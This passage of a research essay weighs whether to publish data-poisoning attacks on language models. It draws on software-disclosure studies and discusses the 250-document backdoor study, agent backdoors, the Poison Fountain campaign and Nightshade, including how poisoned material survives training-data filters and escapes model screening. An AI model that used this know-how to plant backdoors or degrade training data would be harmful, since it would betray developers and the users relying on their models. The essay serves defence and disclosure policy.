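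A trusted outside body could solve part of this problem by repeating a withheld experiment and reporting whether the attack and the defence both worked. An organisation like the UK AI Security Institute, which already worked with Anthropic on the 250-document study, could do this. Outsiders could then judge a developer's claims, but smaller developers would still not know what to look for.

### The cruxes, with invented numbers

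The three positions part mainly over four questions of fact.

1. Would attackers find the method anyway? Supporters of full disclosure suspect that some already have it. The case for withholding assumes that few could find it soon.
2. How many attacks does publication add? In software, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* finds that full disclosure makes attacks spread faster, but a poisoner faces obstacles that a software attacker doesn't.
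3. Does publication bring a fix sooner than a private warning would? It reaches more people who might help, but they may not work on defence. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) finds that researchers in the field produce more work on attacks than on defences.
4. Is a fix possible at all, and would it reach everyone who needs it?

Some invented numbers show how the answers interact. Suppose that attackers who know a secret method carry out 1 attack a month, that publication raises this to 5, and that attacks stop once developers have a fix. If developers need 3 months to find a fix in secret and 2 months in public, secrecy leads to 3 attacks and publication to 10, so publication does more harm even though it brings the fix sooner.

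Now suppose that secrecy brings no fix within 24 months, perhaps because too few people are working on the problem. It then costs 24 attacks over that period. Publication does better only if it brings a fix within 4.8 months, since 4.8 months at 5 attacks a month also comes to 24. In general, publication wins when

5 × months to a fix in public < secret attacks per month × months to a fix in secret.

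The rate of secret attacks therefore matters a great deal. The following table varies it and keeps the rate after publication at 5.

| Secret attacks per month | Attacks if a secret fix takes 3 months (publication: 10) | Attacks if secrecy brings no fix in 24 months | In that case, publication must bring a fix within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 6 | 1.2 months |
| 1 | 3 | 24 | 4.8 months |
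| 2 | 6 | 48 | 9.6 months |
| 4 | 12 | 96 | 19.2 months |

When a secret fix takes 3 months, publication does better than secrecy if there are more than about 3.3 secret attacks a month. The actual rate is the number defenders are least likely to know. Aitel asked Swire, "Do you know if you got hacked today?", and contrasted hacking with the theft of a chair, which anyone would notice. Backdoors are even harder to notice than most break-ins.

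The next table uses the same numbers to compare all three positions over 24 months. The rate of secret attacks is again 1 a month. Researchers tell developers privately under both withholding and coordinated disclosure, but coordinated disclosure has a 3-month deadline.

| What happens | Withholding | Coordinated disclosure | Full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers find a fix in secret after 3 months | 3 | 3 | 10 |
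| Only publication brings a fix, 2 months later | 24 | 13 | 10 |
| Nobody finds a fix | 24 | 108 | 120 |

Coordinated disclosure is a good hedge in the first two rows. It matches the best result when developers can find the fix in private, and comes close when they need outside help. In the last row it does almost as badly as full disclosure, because the deadline passes and attackers get the method while defenders get nothing. A researcher considering a deadline for a poisoning attack should therefore have some reason to think a fix is possible.

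For weaknesses in how models learn, developers are more likely to find a mitigation than a complete fix. After publication, a mitigation has to stop 80% of attacks to bring the rate from 5 a month back down to 1, the rate under secrecy. A mitigation that stopped 90% of attacks and arrived after 2 months would allow 10 attacks before it arrived and 11 in the remaining 22 months. The total of 21 is only slightly better than the 24 under secrecy.

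The example also counts every attack as equally harmful, which favours secrecy if the people who discover the method on their own are the most dangerous. One secret attack by a government could do more damage than five by amateurs who copied the method from a paper.

Finally, a researcher could publish the finding and withhold the method. Suppose this raised attacks only from 1 a month to 2, because most readers couldn't work out the method themselves. It would then do better than complete secrecy if it led to a fix within 12 months, whereas publishing everything would have to lead to one within 4.8 months.

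## Does publication make defenders act?

Supporters of full disclosure said in 2001 that software makers fixed flaws only under public pressure. Researchers could test this claim because patches have release dates. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that publication brings patches sooner. Later evidence is more mixed, and nearly all of it concerns flaws that somebody knew how to fix.

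### How much sooner the patches came

The study covers 420 flaws from 2000 to 2003, drawn from the records of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. Several makers often had to patch the same flaw in their own products, so the researchers counted each pairing of flaw and maker separately, for a total of 1,429 cases. They estimated how a maker's patching speed changed once the flaw was public.

Software makers were nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch on any given day once a flaw was public as they were while it was secret. Instant publication brought patches 35 days earlier on average. Makers also patched severe flaws faster than mild ones, and open-source makers were quicker than closed-source ones.

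Makers responded more slowly to flaws that had not come through CERT/CC. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier version of the study, suggests that CERT/CC communicated better with makers and that its analysis of a flaw was useful to them. That version put the gain from instant publication at almost 29 days, which differs from the later estimate by about a week.

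The researchers' explanation is that publication makes delay more expensive for the maker. Patching quickly costs the maker money, while a slow patch leaves customers exposed, and the maker bears only part of their losses, for example when some of them leave for a competitor. While the flaw is secret, customers suffer losses only if an attacker finds it independently. Publication raises their expected losses and therefore the amount the maker expects to bear, so the maker becomes willing to pay for a faster patch.

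A simplified version of this model, with made-up figures, looks like this. Suppose that a patch delivered in *t* days costs the maker 900/*t*, and that customers lose *L* a day until it arrives, of which the maker bears a share *s*. The maker's total cost is

900/*t* + *s* × *L* × *t*,

which is lowest when *t* = 30/√(*s* × *L*). If the maker bears a quarter of the losses, and customers lose 1 a day while the flaw is secret, the maker will take 60 days. If publication raises the losses to 4 a day, it will take 30.

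The study's main weakness is that the researchers didn't choose which flaws became public, so the public flaws may have been easier to patch, or different in some other way that affected how fast makers patched them. The data are also old. Publication may have helped partly by reaching makers that had no email address for reports, a benefit that doesn't apply to a maker with a working address today. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) cites an analysis showing that, from 2008 on, makers fixed 80% of flaws before disclosure.

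The study also covers only the release of the patch, which users still have to install. Publicity seems to have less effect on that step. According to data that SC Magazine reported, users installed patches no faster when an exploit had come out before the patch. When the exploit came out after the patch, users had fixed 49.1% of cases after three months and 70.6% after a year.

### A reanalysis that may point the other way

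Arora and colleagues checked their result on a second public data set and found it consistent. Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses data that Arora and colleagues had shared, covering flaws from 2001 to 2003 in the US National Vulnerability Database. In the raw data, published flaws stayed unpatched for longer than secret ones, the opposite of what the study found. The blogger suspected that finders reported the most severe flaws privately and that makers dealt with those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of maker, the blogger concluded that patches for privately reported flaws took 35% longer, and later raised this to 63%.

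That conclusion appears to be backwards. The blogger used a Cox model, a standard way of analysing how long something takes to happen, in which a ratio above 1 means that the event, here a patch, tends to come *sooner*. The 35% comes from a ratio of about 1.35 for private reporting, so privately reported flaws tended to be patched faster. The rest of the output supports this reading, because the ratios for severe flaws and open-source makers are also above 1, and Arora and colleagues found that patches came sooner in both cases.

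The output also implies that the effect changed from year to year. In 2001, makers patched privately reported flaws of average severity at about 2.8 times the rate of published ones. The ratio was about 1.4 in 2002 and 0.7 in 2003. Only the 2003 figure agrees with the 2010 study. The blogger called the model's general quality "very poor", and even the later version accounted for less than a quarter of the variation. So the reanalysis isn't strong evidence against the study, but nobody should cite it as support.

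### Deadlines and the threat of publication

Someone who finds a flaw can also put pressure on the software's maker by threatening to publish it. The Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to makers, announced on 4 August 2010 that it would start publishing flaws six months after reporting them. *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?* (McQueen, Wright and Wellman, 2011) compared flaws reported in the first 87 days after the announcement with flaws from an 87-day period that began about nine months before it.

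| | Before the deadline | After the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 56 | 81 |
| Median days from report to patch or publication | 190 | 118 |
| Not patched within six months | 51.8% | 25.9% |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

For every 100 flaws, makers fixed about 26 more within six months, but about 13 more became public with no patch. The researchers did not measure how much harm those 13 did, so it is unclear whether the faster patches were worth it. The deadline may not have caused all of the faster patching, because Google and the security company Rapid7 announced their own deadlines in the same year, which also put pressure on makers.

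Google's Project Zero has kept a stricter deadline for longer. Google (2015) reported that makers had met the 90-day limit for 85% of the first 154 flaws they fixed. By 2019, that share had reached 97.7% (Willis, 2020). The average time to a fix fell from about 80 days in 2018 to 52 days in 2021 (Schoen, 2022).

Makers have since become slower, at least with the flaws that Project Zero now reports. The team's public list for June to December 2025 gives fix times for 37 flaws, which average about 81 days. Roughly a third of the fixes took more than 90 days and four took more than 104. Another flaw was still unfixed in March 2026, after its deadline. Schoen warned that the earlier samples were small and that the team's researchers chose their own targets. Both are also true of the newer figures, so the longer times may reflect harder flaws rather than slower makers. But the deadline was 90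 days in both 2021 and 2025, so a deadline alone doesn't determine how fast makers work.

Project Zero's record probably also overstates how much deadlines improve overall security. Schoen acknowledges that makers may act faster on the team's reports than on other people's, because they trust the reports and know that the team will publish. Project Zero also says that some makers have prioritized flaws the team reported over others that had no deadline, so part of the speed comes from delaying other repairs.

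On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its "90+30" rule. It will now publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not there is a fix, and will shorten the limit to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). The team phased in the change after consulting the makers to which it reports most flaws, who said that a sudden cut would expose users and that makers who couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. The second concern applies especially to weaknesses with no known fix.

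Schoen's figures for web browsers suggest that a deadline can speed up the release of a finished patch. Across 75 flaws in three browsers, developers took an average of 9 days to produce a public patch and another 37 to release it to users, so most of the delay came after they had solved the problem. Developers can shorten that delay by releasing updates more often, as Google did when it moved Chrome from a six-week release cycle to a four-week one. Developers facing a learned backdoor would still be looking for a fix, and a deadline helps much less with that.

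### Why the study is hard to repeat

To repeat the 2010 study, researchers would need to know when each maker learned of a flaw, when the flaw became public and when the patch came out. Most public records contain only one of these dates. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) examined 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. It found a disclosure date for 98% of them and some dated evidence of a patch for 15.7%, but no public record of when any maker was told, so nobody can calculate how long the makers took to patch them.

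Other recent work measures what happens after publication but doesn't compare it with secrecy. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of 3,094 flaws, of which 26.4% were still unpatched 30 days after disclosure. It also cites a study of Python packages in which developers addressed about 41% of reported flaws only after publication, with a median delay of two months. So developers often don't fix flaws quickly after publication, though they might have been even slower without it.

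In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) also analysed how long vendors took to release patches, and concluded that vendors reacted faster under pressure from legislation.

### What the model predicts for AI developers

Arora and colleagues' reasoning gives several reasons to expect a weaker response from AI developers. The first is that new filtering or retraining costs far more than a typical patch.

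The developer may also bear a very small share of the losses. If an AI agent runs an attacker's command, the agent's owner will see a break-in, if they notice anything, and may never trace it to a document in the model's training data. Customers can't punish a developer for harm they blame on something else. They also can't easily compare developers. Each software flaw in the 2010 study affected 3.4 makers on average, and customers could see which of them had released a patch. Customers have no such public sign of which AI developer has the cleanest training data.

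The following table applies the simplified model to these two differences. As before, publication raises customers' losses from 1 to 4 a day.

| | Days to a fix if secret | Days to a fix if published |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software flaw | 60 | 30 |
| The maker bears 1% of losses instead of 25% | 300 | 150 |
| A fix costs 100 times as much | 600 | 300 |
| Both | 3,000 | 1,500 |

Publication halves the time in every row, but in the last row customers are still exposed for about four years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that publication raises losses immediately and that the developer notices. A poisoning attack can take months to have any effect, and until then the developer sees no extra losses and has no extra reason to hurry.

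Developers also have some reasons to act. Companies such as Anthropic use their own models internally, and a developer bears the full loss when an attacker hijacks an agent it uses itself. Publicity about an attack method may also hurt a developer's reputation before anyone uses the method. Some mitigations take little work, and a developer can remove an agent's permissions in an afternoon without changing the training data. If this reasoning is roughly right, publication should lead fairly soon to tools for scanning models and restrictions on agents, and to cleaner pretraining data much later or not at all.

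### What developers have done since October 2025

The 250-document study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came out on 9 October 2025. Microsoft's scanner for backdoored models followed in 2026. On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's security researchers and its AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, published a warning about coding agents. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned copies of models can let an attacker run code on someone else's computer.

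This fits the prediction that scanners would come early, but the order of events doesn't show that the 250-document study caused any of it. Microsoft sells security software, so it would have had a commercial reason to work on backdoors anyway. The US government had also been funding backdoor-detection research through its TrojAI programme for years before the study. The study more plausibly led to the agent backdoor that two of its researchers went on to build, but that gave defenders another attack to deal with rather than a defence.

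Developers have also begun to say more about where their training data come from. OpenAI and Anthropic both published summaries of their sources in 2026, but they did so because the EU's AI Act required it. The Act became law in 2024, before the study came out, so the study can't have caused the requirement. This is closer to what Temizkan and colleagues found, since legislation produced an industry-wide response that no single paper could have required.

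Anthropic's response is hard to date for another reason. It helped to run the experiments, so it knew the result before other developers did and could have started on defences well before October 2025. A developer that only read the paper would have started later. Measuring both responses from the publication date would therefore make Anthropic look faster than it was. Missing report dates create the same problem for software.

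The clearest evidence on poisoning comes from the image datasets, and it favours private contact over publication. Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of ten datasets, and six of those datasets adopted hashes. None of the three large datasets released after the paper came out did so. These numbers are small, but sending the fix directly to maintainers seems to have done more than the paper alone.

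For frontier developers, the most important measure would be a complete record of what goes into training. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, describes good practice as tracking all training data in a way that nobody could secretly alter, preventing anyone from swapping a released model for a different one, and auditing the finished model for hidden behaviour. The author suspects that frontier companies currently do only the audit reliably, but makes clear that this is a guess.

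The same note proposes that researchers build models with worrying hidden loyalties, partly in the hope that the demonstrations would push companies to improve their security. Schneier had earlier wanted working exploit code for much the same reason. But a software maker could respond to the pressure by writing a patch, while an AI company would have to build new infrastructure for its data, which could take much longer.

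Outsiders can't see most of the evidence that would show whether publication makes defenders act. AIAL found that no provider names the specific websites it crawls, so outsiders can't tell whether a developer dropped a vulnerable source after reading a paper. A developer may describe a search for hidden behaviour in a system card, the report it publishes with a new model, but finding none means little unless the developer also says how often the same search finds backdoors its own staff have planted.

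A change to a company's safety framework, the policy in which it commits itself to safeguards, would be good evidence that publication made it act if the company named poisoning research as the reason. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, would encourage poisoning research only if it covered weaknesses in training as well as flaws in a running product. Spending on defences would count as evidence only if the company reported it separately from general security spending and gave a start date. Otherwise the company could relabel existing work as a response to an alarming paper.

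Developers may have good reasons to stay silent about their defences, so their silence doesn't prove that they have done nothing. Forethought suggests that companies might need to keep details of their filters and audits secret if attackers could practise against them. Even then, a developer could publish when it introduced a defence and what share of planted poison the defence caught.

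## Does publication bring attacks?

*Investigating Zero-Day Attacks* (Bilge and Dumitras, 2013) notes that most people on both sides of the disclosure debate agree that publishing a flaw leads to more attacks on it. Supporters of full disclosure even rely on this, because the prospect of attacks makes software makers patch faster. The two sides disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks, which depends partly on how many there are. Researchers have counted them in several ways, with results ranging from no increase to a 100,000-fold increase.

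### Attacks before and after disclosure

In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used records from the Honeynet Project, which runs decoy computers and logs attempts to break into them. They compared attacks on secret flaws, published flaws without a patch, and published flaws with a patch. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's summary, published flaws with a patch attracted the most attacks on average.

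The timing of the attacks helps explain this odd result. Attacks on a secret flaw rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. When a patch came out for a secret flaw, attacks jumped and then gradually declined. A patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, although they slowly rose again later. Arora and colleagues took this as a sign that attackers learn a lot from patches. Attackers have reason to study patches because many users don't install them promptly.

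Decoys mainly catch people who scan the internet for any vulnerable machine. A spy who aims a secret exploit at one company would probably never touch them, so the study may well undercount attacks on secret flaws. The results suggest that one cause of attacks would not apply to poisoning, because when a weakness in how models learn becomes public, there is no patch for attackers to study.

Bilge and Dumitras had better data on real victims. They used Symantec's records of the program files that consenting customers had downloaded on 11 million Windows computers between 2008 and 2011, including malicious files that no antivirus product recognised at the time. For each published flaw, they identified the malware known to exploit it and searched the records for the earliest copy. If a copy had appeared before the flaw became public, attackers had already been exploiting the flaw in secret.

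They found 18 such flaws, and nobody had previously known about the secret attacks on 11 of them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, ranging from 19 days to 30 months. For 15 of the 18 flaws, they hit fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. The Conficker worm was an exception, infecting about 370,000 machines over more than two months before anyone detected it.

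After disclosure, the number of malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by as much as 100,000-fold. This figure counts different versions of malware, not break-ins, so an attacker who repackages one exploit a thousand times adds a thousand to the count. Bilge and Dumitras doubted that repackaging could explain the whole increase and thought that other criminals were reusing exploits that had already worked. But disclosure also gives malware authors a new reason to repackage, since antivirus companies begin to recognise the old files. The number of victims probably rose by much less than 100,000-fold.

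The automatic search also missed many attacks, such as those carried out through websites. Symantec's analysts listed 43 secretly exploited flaws over the same four years, and the search missed about eight of these a year. The download records began only in February 2008, so the true durations may be longer.

A more basic limit is that attackers knew about all 18 flaws before disclosure. The study therefore shows how an attack spreads from a few people to many once it is public, but not how often publication creates an attack where there was none. The researchers also report that, among flaws attackers exploited only after disclosure, the first exploits appeared within 30 days in 42% of cases.

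If poisoning followed the same pattern, publication would add many attackers to the few already working in secret, which is bad when nobody has a fix. Those few can still do more harm than the many who follow. Stuxnet, a worm built to sabotage industrial equipment, used one of the 18 flaws, and other malware had been exploiting that flaw for more than two years before disclosure.

*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compared full and limited disclosure of security flaws. It found that full disclosure made attacks spread faster. The first attack also tended to come sooner, and attackers reached a larger share of the possible targets. But the total number of attacks was no higher, so full disclosure mostly made them happen earlier.

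In software, an early attack does more harm than a late one, because fewer users have installed the patch. This matters less for a weakness that nobody can patch, since targets are no safer a year later. So if publishing a poisoning method only brought forward attacks that would have happened anyway, it would do less harm than publishing a software flaw. Both groups of flaws in the study became known in some form, so it can't show what would have happened if the finders had told nobody.

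Full disclosure also had a larger effect in periods when people reported many flaws. The researchers suspected that attackers deliberately target these periods, when security staff have too much to do. If they are right, publishing an attack in a quiet week could reduce the harm.

### Exploit code released before the patch

The studies so far concern the publication of flaws. Kenna Security, which sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, instead studied the publication of exploit code with the Cyentia Institute. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* describes their analysis of 473 flaws that attackers had used. When exploit code came out before the patch, attackers gained an average head start of 47 days. Security teams also took longer to fix the flaw, even once they had the patch.

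Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* uses records from nearly 500 organisations and 13 million devices. When exploit code came out before the patch, exploitation began 98 days earlier on average. Flaws with public exploit code were exploited nearly 15 times as much as flaws without it, and at six times as many organisations.

The 15-fold difference doesn't mean that releasing code multiplies attacks by 15, because people write exploits for flaws that look worth exploiting, usually in popular products, and criminals would have favoured many of those flaws anyway. Kenna and Cyentia also noted in their earlier analysis that some of the increase might be attacks that were already happening but that defenders could only now detect. Security companies can use published code to write signatures, the patterns their products use to recognise attacks.

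The later report partly answers this. Signatures took longer to appear when exploit code came out before the patch, apparently because coordinated releases let everyone prepare. Better detection therefore probably doesn't explain the 98 days. It could still inflate the 15-fold figure, since a company can write a signature much more easily for an exploit it can download than for one it has never seen.

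Most published exploits, however, seem to lead to no attacks. VulnCheck, a company that tracks which flaws attackers use, counted more than 14,000 exploits for over 10,000 flaws catalogued in 2025. Attackers had used about 1% of that year's flaws by the end of December (Condon, 2026, *Introducing the 2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report*).

The share of flaws attacked is only slightly higher among those with an exploit. VulnCheck recorded first attacks on 884 flaws in 2025, of which 47.7%, or about 420, carried 2025 catalogue numbers. Even if all 420 had an exploit, attackers used only about 4% of the flaws that had one. This is partly because AI models wrote a growing number of the exploits, and many of these didn't work. Criminals also attacked flaws that had no published code. A third of the 2025 flaws known to have been used in ransomware attacks still had no public or commercial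 exploit in January 2026.

A researcher who releases code for a poisoning attack should probably expect something similar. Most likely no attacker will use it, but there is a small chance that many will. The researcher can't easily tell in advance which will happen, though an attack that takes little skill and targets a widely used product is clearly riskier to release.

### What a negative time to exploit means

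Time to exploit roughly measures how much warning defenders get. Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, calculates it as the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. It has fallen steeply, according to two Help Net Security articles, *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* and *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

| Year | Average time to exploit |
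|---|---|
| 2018 | 63 days |
| 2021–22 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 | −7 days (estimate) |

In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) takes the latest figure to mean that attackers now routinely exploit flaws before a patch is out. The figure doesn't support the stronger conclusion that attackers no longer need anyone to publish anything.

The average combines two very different groups. Attackers used 97 of the 138 flaws in the 2023 sample before a patch existed, and the other 41 only afterwards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit seven flaws 25 days before the patch and three flaws 35 days after it. The average is −7 days, even though publication may have prompted every attack on those three. The average can also fall because attackers find more secret flaws or exploit patched ones faster, and Mandiant saw both in 2023.

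The fall in the average from 63 days in 2018 to −7 also makes the change look more dramatic than it was. Mandiant reported that most exploitation in 2018 and 2019 already came before the patch or within a few days of it, so a small number of very late attacks presumably pulled the 2018 average up.

Another difficulty is that Mandiant measures time to exploit from the patch, not from disclosure. Suppose a researcher publishes a flaw on Monday, criminals use it on Tuesday, and the patch arrives the following Monday. The time to exploit is −6 days, although the criminals may have learned of the flaw from the researcher. Mandiant would also call this a zero-day, which it defines as a flaw that attackers used before a patch was publicly available. A negative figure can therefore result either from attackers finding flaws on their own or from full disclosure before a patch.

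Finally, time to exploit measures only when the first attack happens. At least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software before the patches shipped in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. If the earliest attacks came before publication, it couldn't have caused them, but it may well have helped the later groups.

VulnCheck's figures are more relevant to the disclosure debate because they count from the day a flaw appears in the public catalogue of software flaws. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) found that 28.96% of the 884 flaws first exploited in 2025 were attacked on or before that day. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports a share of 23.43% of 495 flaws for the first half of 2026. So for roughly three quarters of the flaws, the first known attack came after publication. The catalogue date is only a stand-in for the date of first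 publication, and Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that the reality is more complex (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). Someone may have described a flaw publicly before it was catalogued.

The median time from catalogue entry to known exploitation was 120 days in 2025 and 80 days in the first half of 2026. Mandiant's figure is −7 days, but Mandiant and VulnCheck observe different kinds of attack. The metrics in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) come from its investigations of targeted attacks, often by spies and well-organised criminals. VulnCheck counts attacks on almost anything, and in early 2026 a third of its new cases involved systems for running websites, such as WordPress and its plugins. Attackers of these systems seem to depend more on published flaws.

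In VulnCheck's data, the number of published flaws grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number of newly exploited flaws grew by only 10%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, compared with 194 and 196 in the two previous years' figures. Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often surfaces late, so the 2026 numbers will rise. But so far, attackers seem to be limited more by time or a shortage of worthwhile targets than by a lack of published information.

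That is mildly reassuring for poisoning. A criminal who can choose among thousands of published software flaws, many of which produce results within days, has little reason to spend months on an attack that may never work. Most people known to have tried poisoning so far have had other motives.

### Poison Fountain

In January 2026 The Register reported on Poison Fountain, a campaign that asks website owners to feed bad training data to AI companies' crawlers. According to the campaign's website, as quoted by Futurism, its members want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which they consider a threat to humanity. The Register's source said members worked for major US AI companies and called the project a weapon.

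Published research reportedly inspired the Poison Fountain campaign. SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data* mentions work showing that poisoning is practical, and *There reportedly is now a “Poison Fountain” that deliberately feed AI crawlers*, from a minor website called The Backdash, names the 250-document study. Anthropic had acknowledged that the study might encourage people to try poisoning.

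The study probably supplied an argument more than a motive, since people who objected to AI companies' use of their work had already been building tools against crawlers and image generators for at least two years. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates Poison Fountain to December 2025, two months after the study came out, so the timing at least fits the reports.

Poison Fountain produces and spreads computer code and technical writing that look normal but contain mistakes, such as broken logic or invented facts. This is not a backdoor, because there is no trigger and no particular behaviour for a model to learn. The members simply hope that models will get worse. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026) calls this kind of attack nontargeted.

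The 250-document study gives them little reason for that hope, because it tested only backdoors. Nobody has shown that 250 faulty programs would make a model noticeably worse at programming, and there is good reason to doubt it. Clean data do little to weaken a backdoor, but the many correct uses of a common function in the training data would probably outweigh a wrong one. To make a model noticeably worse at some topic, Poison Fountain would probably need to supply a substantial share of the training data on it.

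Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence on how far the material has spread. They collected 2,000 samples of it in August 2026, and three of them checked 322 by hand and found at least one mistake in 68%. They then ran the samples through public versions of the filters that developers use. A filter system for code kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's programs, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Three systems for web text kept 0.1%, 13.0% and 50.8% of the prose. None of the systems removed anything for being wrong.

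Language models weren't much better at spotting the mistakes. Zhang and colleagues gave six of them the same checklist as the human reviewers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the human reviewers scored 0.92 with one another, while the models scored between 0.16 and 0.57 against the human verdicts. A developer therefore can't rely on models like these to screen its data for such errors.

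Getting past a filter matters only if AI companies collect the material. Zhang and colleagues searched the Common Crawl archive for January to June 2026 and found 14 documents from Poison Fountain, a tiny number for a campaign that aims to degrade whole models. All 14 came from the developer's own server, and the archive had no record of another website that served the material. The true number may be higher, because the researchers could check only addresses that people had disclosed, and AI companies also run private crawlers. For the high survival rate of code to matter, somebody must also put the faulty programs where AI companies collect code, such as GitHub.

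The campaign also seems to depend largely on one person. Its developer wrote more than half of the posts in its Reddit forum and released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Zhang and colleagues studied communities for and against AI and found that only 4.6% of the actions people discussed or took against AI involved data poisoning.

Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on the material, so they don't know whether it does any damage, and there appears to be no public report of it harming a model. They did find output from another protest tool, Nepenthes, in FineWeb, a public training dataset. Nepenthes traps crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. The researchers searched more than 443 million FineWeb documents and found one of these pages, which is harmless on its own.

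Some other incidents that the press describes as poisoning probably did not involve training. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who posted an invented ranking of reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and found chatbots repeating it within 24 hours. That is far too quick for a developer to have collected the page, trained a model on it and released the model, so the chatbots almost certainly found the page through a live web search. Removing the page should therefore stop the behaviour, which it would not do if a model had already trained on it.

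### Nightshade

Researchers have released one poisoning tool that ordinary people could use, Nightshade, which came out in January 2024. It lets artists alter their pictures before posting them online. The changes are hard to see, but a model trained on enough of these pictures learns the wrong association, so a request for a dog might produce something else. According to Zhang and colleagues, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt a model's response to a particular prompt, and people downloaded the tool 250,000 times in its first five days.

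Nightshade is closer to a backdoor than Poison Fountain is, because the damage shows up only with certain prompts. But those prompts contain ordinary words that many users type, so the developer has a good chance of noticing the damage. Many artists also see the tool as protection, since it affects only companies that train on their pictures.

Nightshade took almost no skill to use, whereas the attacks in the papers on web comments and agent backdoors would take a good deal, even with the code. It also reached a large group of people who already had a grievance and their own pictures to alter. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's prediction that a finished tool adds most to what amateurs can do. But download counts don't show how many altered pictures went online or how many reached a training set.

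Other researchers have since weakened the protection. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which model trainers got around such tools by adapting their training or by simple processing, such as enlarging the picture. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) describes an improved version of a standard component in image generators. Models that used it resisted the poison when the researchers fine-tuned them on 10,000 images with varying amounts of Nightshade, even when the alterations were visible.

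LightShed, another countermeasure from 2025, removes the alterations before training. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that LightShed uses a neural network trained to reconstruct only what the protection tool added to a picture. If the reconstruction looks like a protection tool's pattern, LightShed flags the picture and subtracts the pattern. This works because current tools add patterns that are more regular than the picture. The same paper explores less regular patterns, which might be harder to remove, so the contest between protection tools and countermeasures will probably continue.

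The release therefore helped both attackers and defenders quite quickly. Training LightShed's network required altered pictures, which anyone could make with the published tool. But the lesson may not carry over to language models. An altered picture is the original plus an addition that a defender can subtract, whereas a poisoned document may be ordinary prose throughout, with nothing extra to remove.

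### Why successful poisoning could go unseen

Published poisoning research has had only modest known consequences so far, but successful poisoning would be hard to notice. Even in software, where antivirus products report from millions of computers, nobody knew about the early attacks on most of the 18 flaws until Bilge and Dumitras looked for them.

Backdoors are even harder to spot, and the documents that create them are easy to miss. Anand notes that a few hundred files can go unnoticed in large, varied training data, and Graf and colleagues make the same point about datasets too large for people to read. Graf and colleagues' largest model still favoured one company after fine-tuning, but by less than three percentage points, which no customer would notice in conversation.

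General damage of the sort Poison Fountain aims to cause would be no easier to identify. A developer doesn't train a second copy of its flagship model on clean data, so it has nothing to compare the poisoned one with. New models usually improve on old ones for many reasons at once. If bad data made a new model slightly worse at programming than it could have been, the developer would see a smaller improvement than it had hoped for, which could have many other causes.

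Someone could in principle repeat Bilge and Dumitras's method of waiting until an attack is public and then searching old records for it. Carlini and colleagues did this for swapped images and found no sign of an attack. But Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request, so searching for copies of known documents wouldn't work. Zhang and colleagues instead had to rely on records of where each page came from. Only AI companies could run such a search on their own data.

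Attacks by people who want publicity, such as a protest movement, are also more likely to come to light. Zhang and colleagues found Poison Fountain's server because people had disclosed its address in public, and they suggest that developers use such disclosures to decide what to block. Criminals or governments planting backdoors would want secrecy, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that none of them has read the research and tried it.

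## Would attackers find the technique anyway?

Keeping an attack secret protects people only until attackers work it out for themselves. When the three positions were compared using invented numbers, many of the results depended on the rate of secret attacks, which in turn depends on how many people discover the method without being told. Security researchers call this independent rediscovery and have measured it for software flaws, though they disagree about how common it is. No one appears to have made a similar measurement for poisoning.

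### How likely rediscovery has to be

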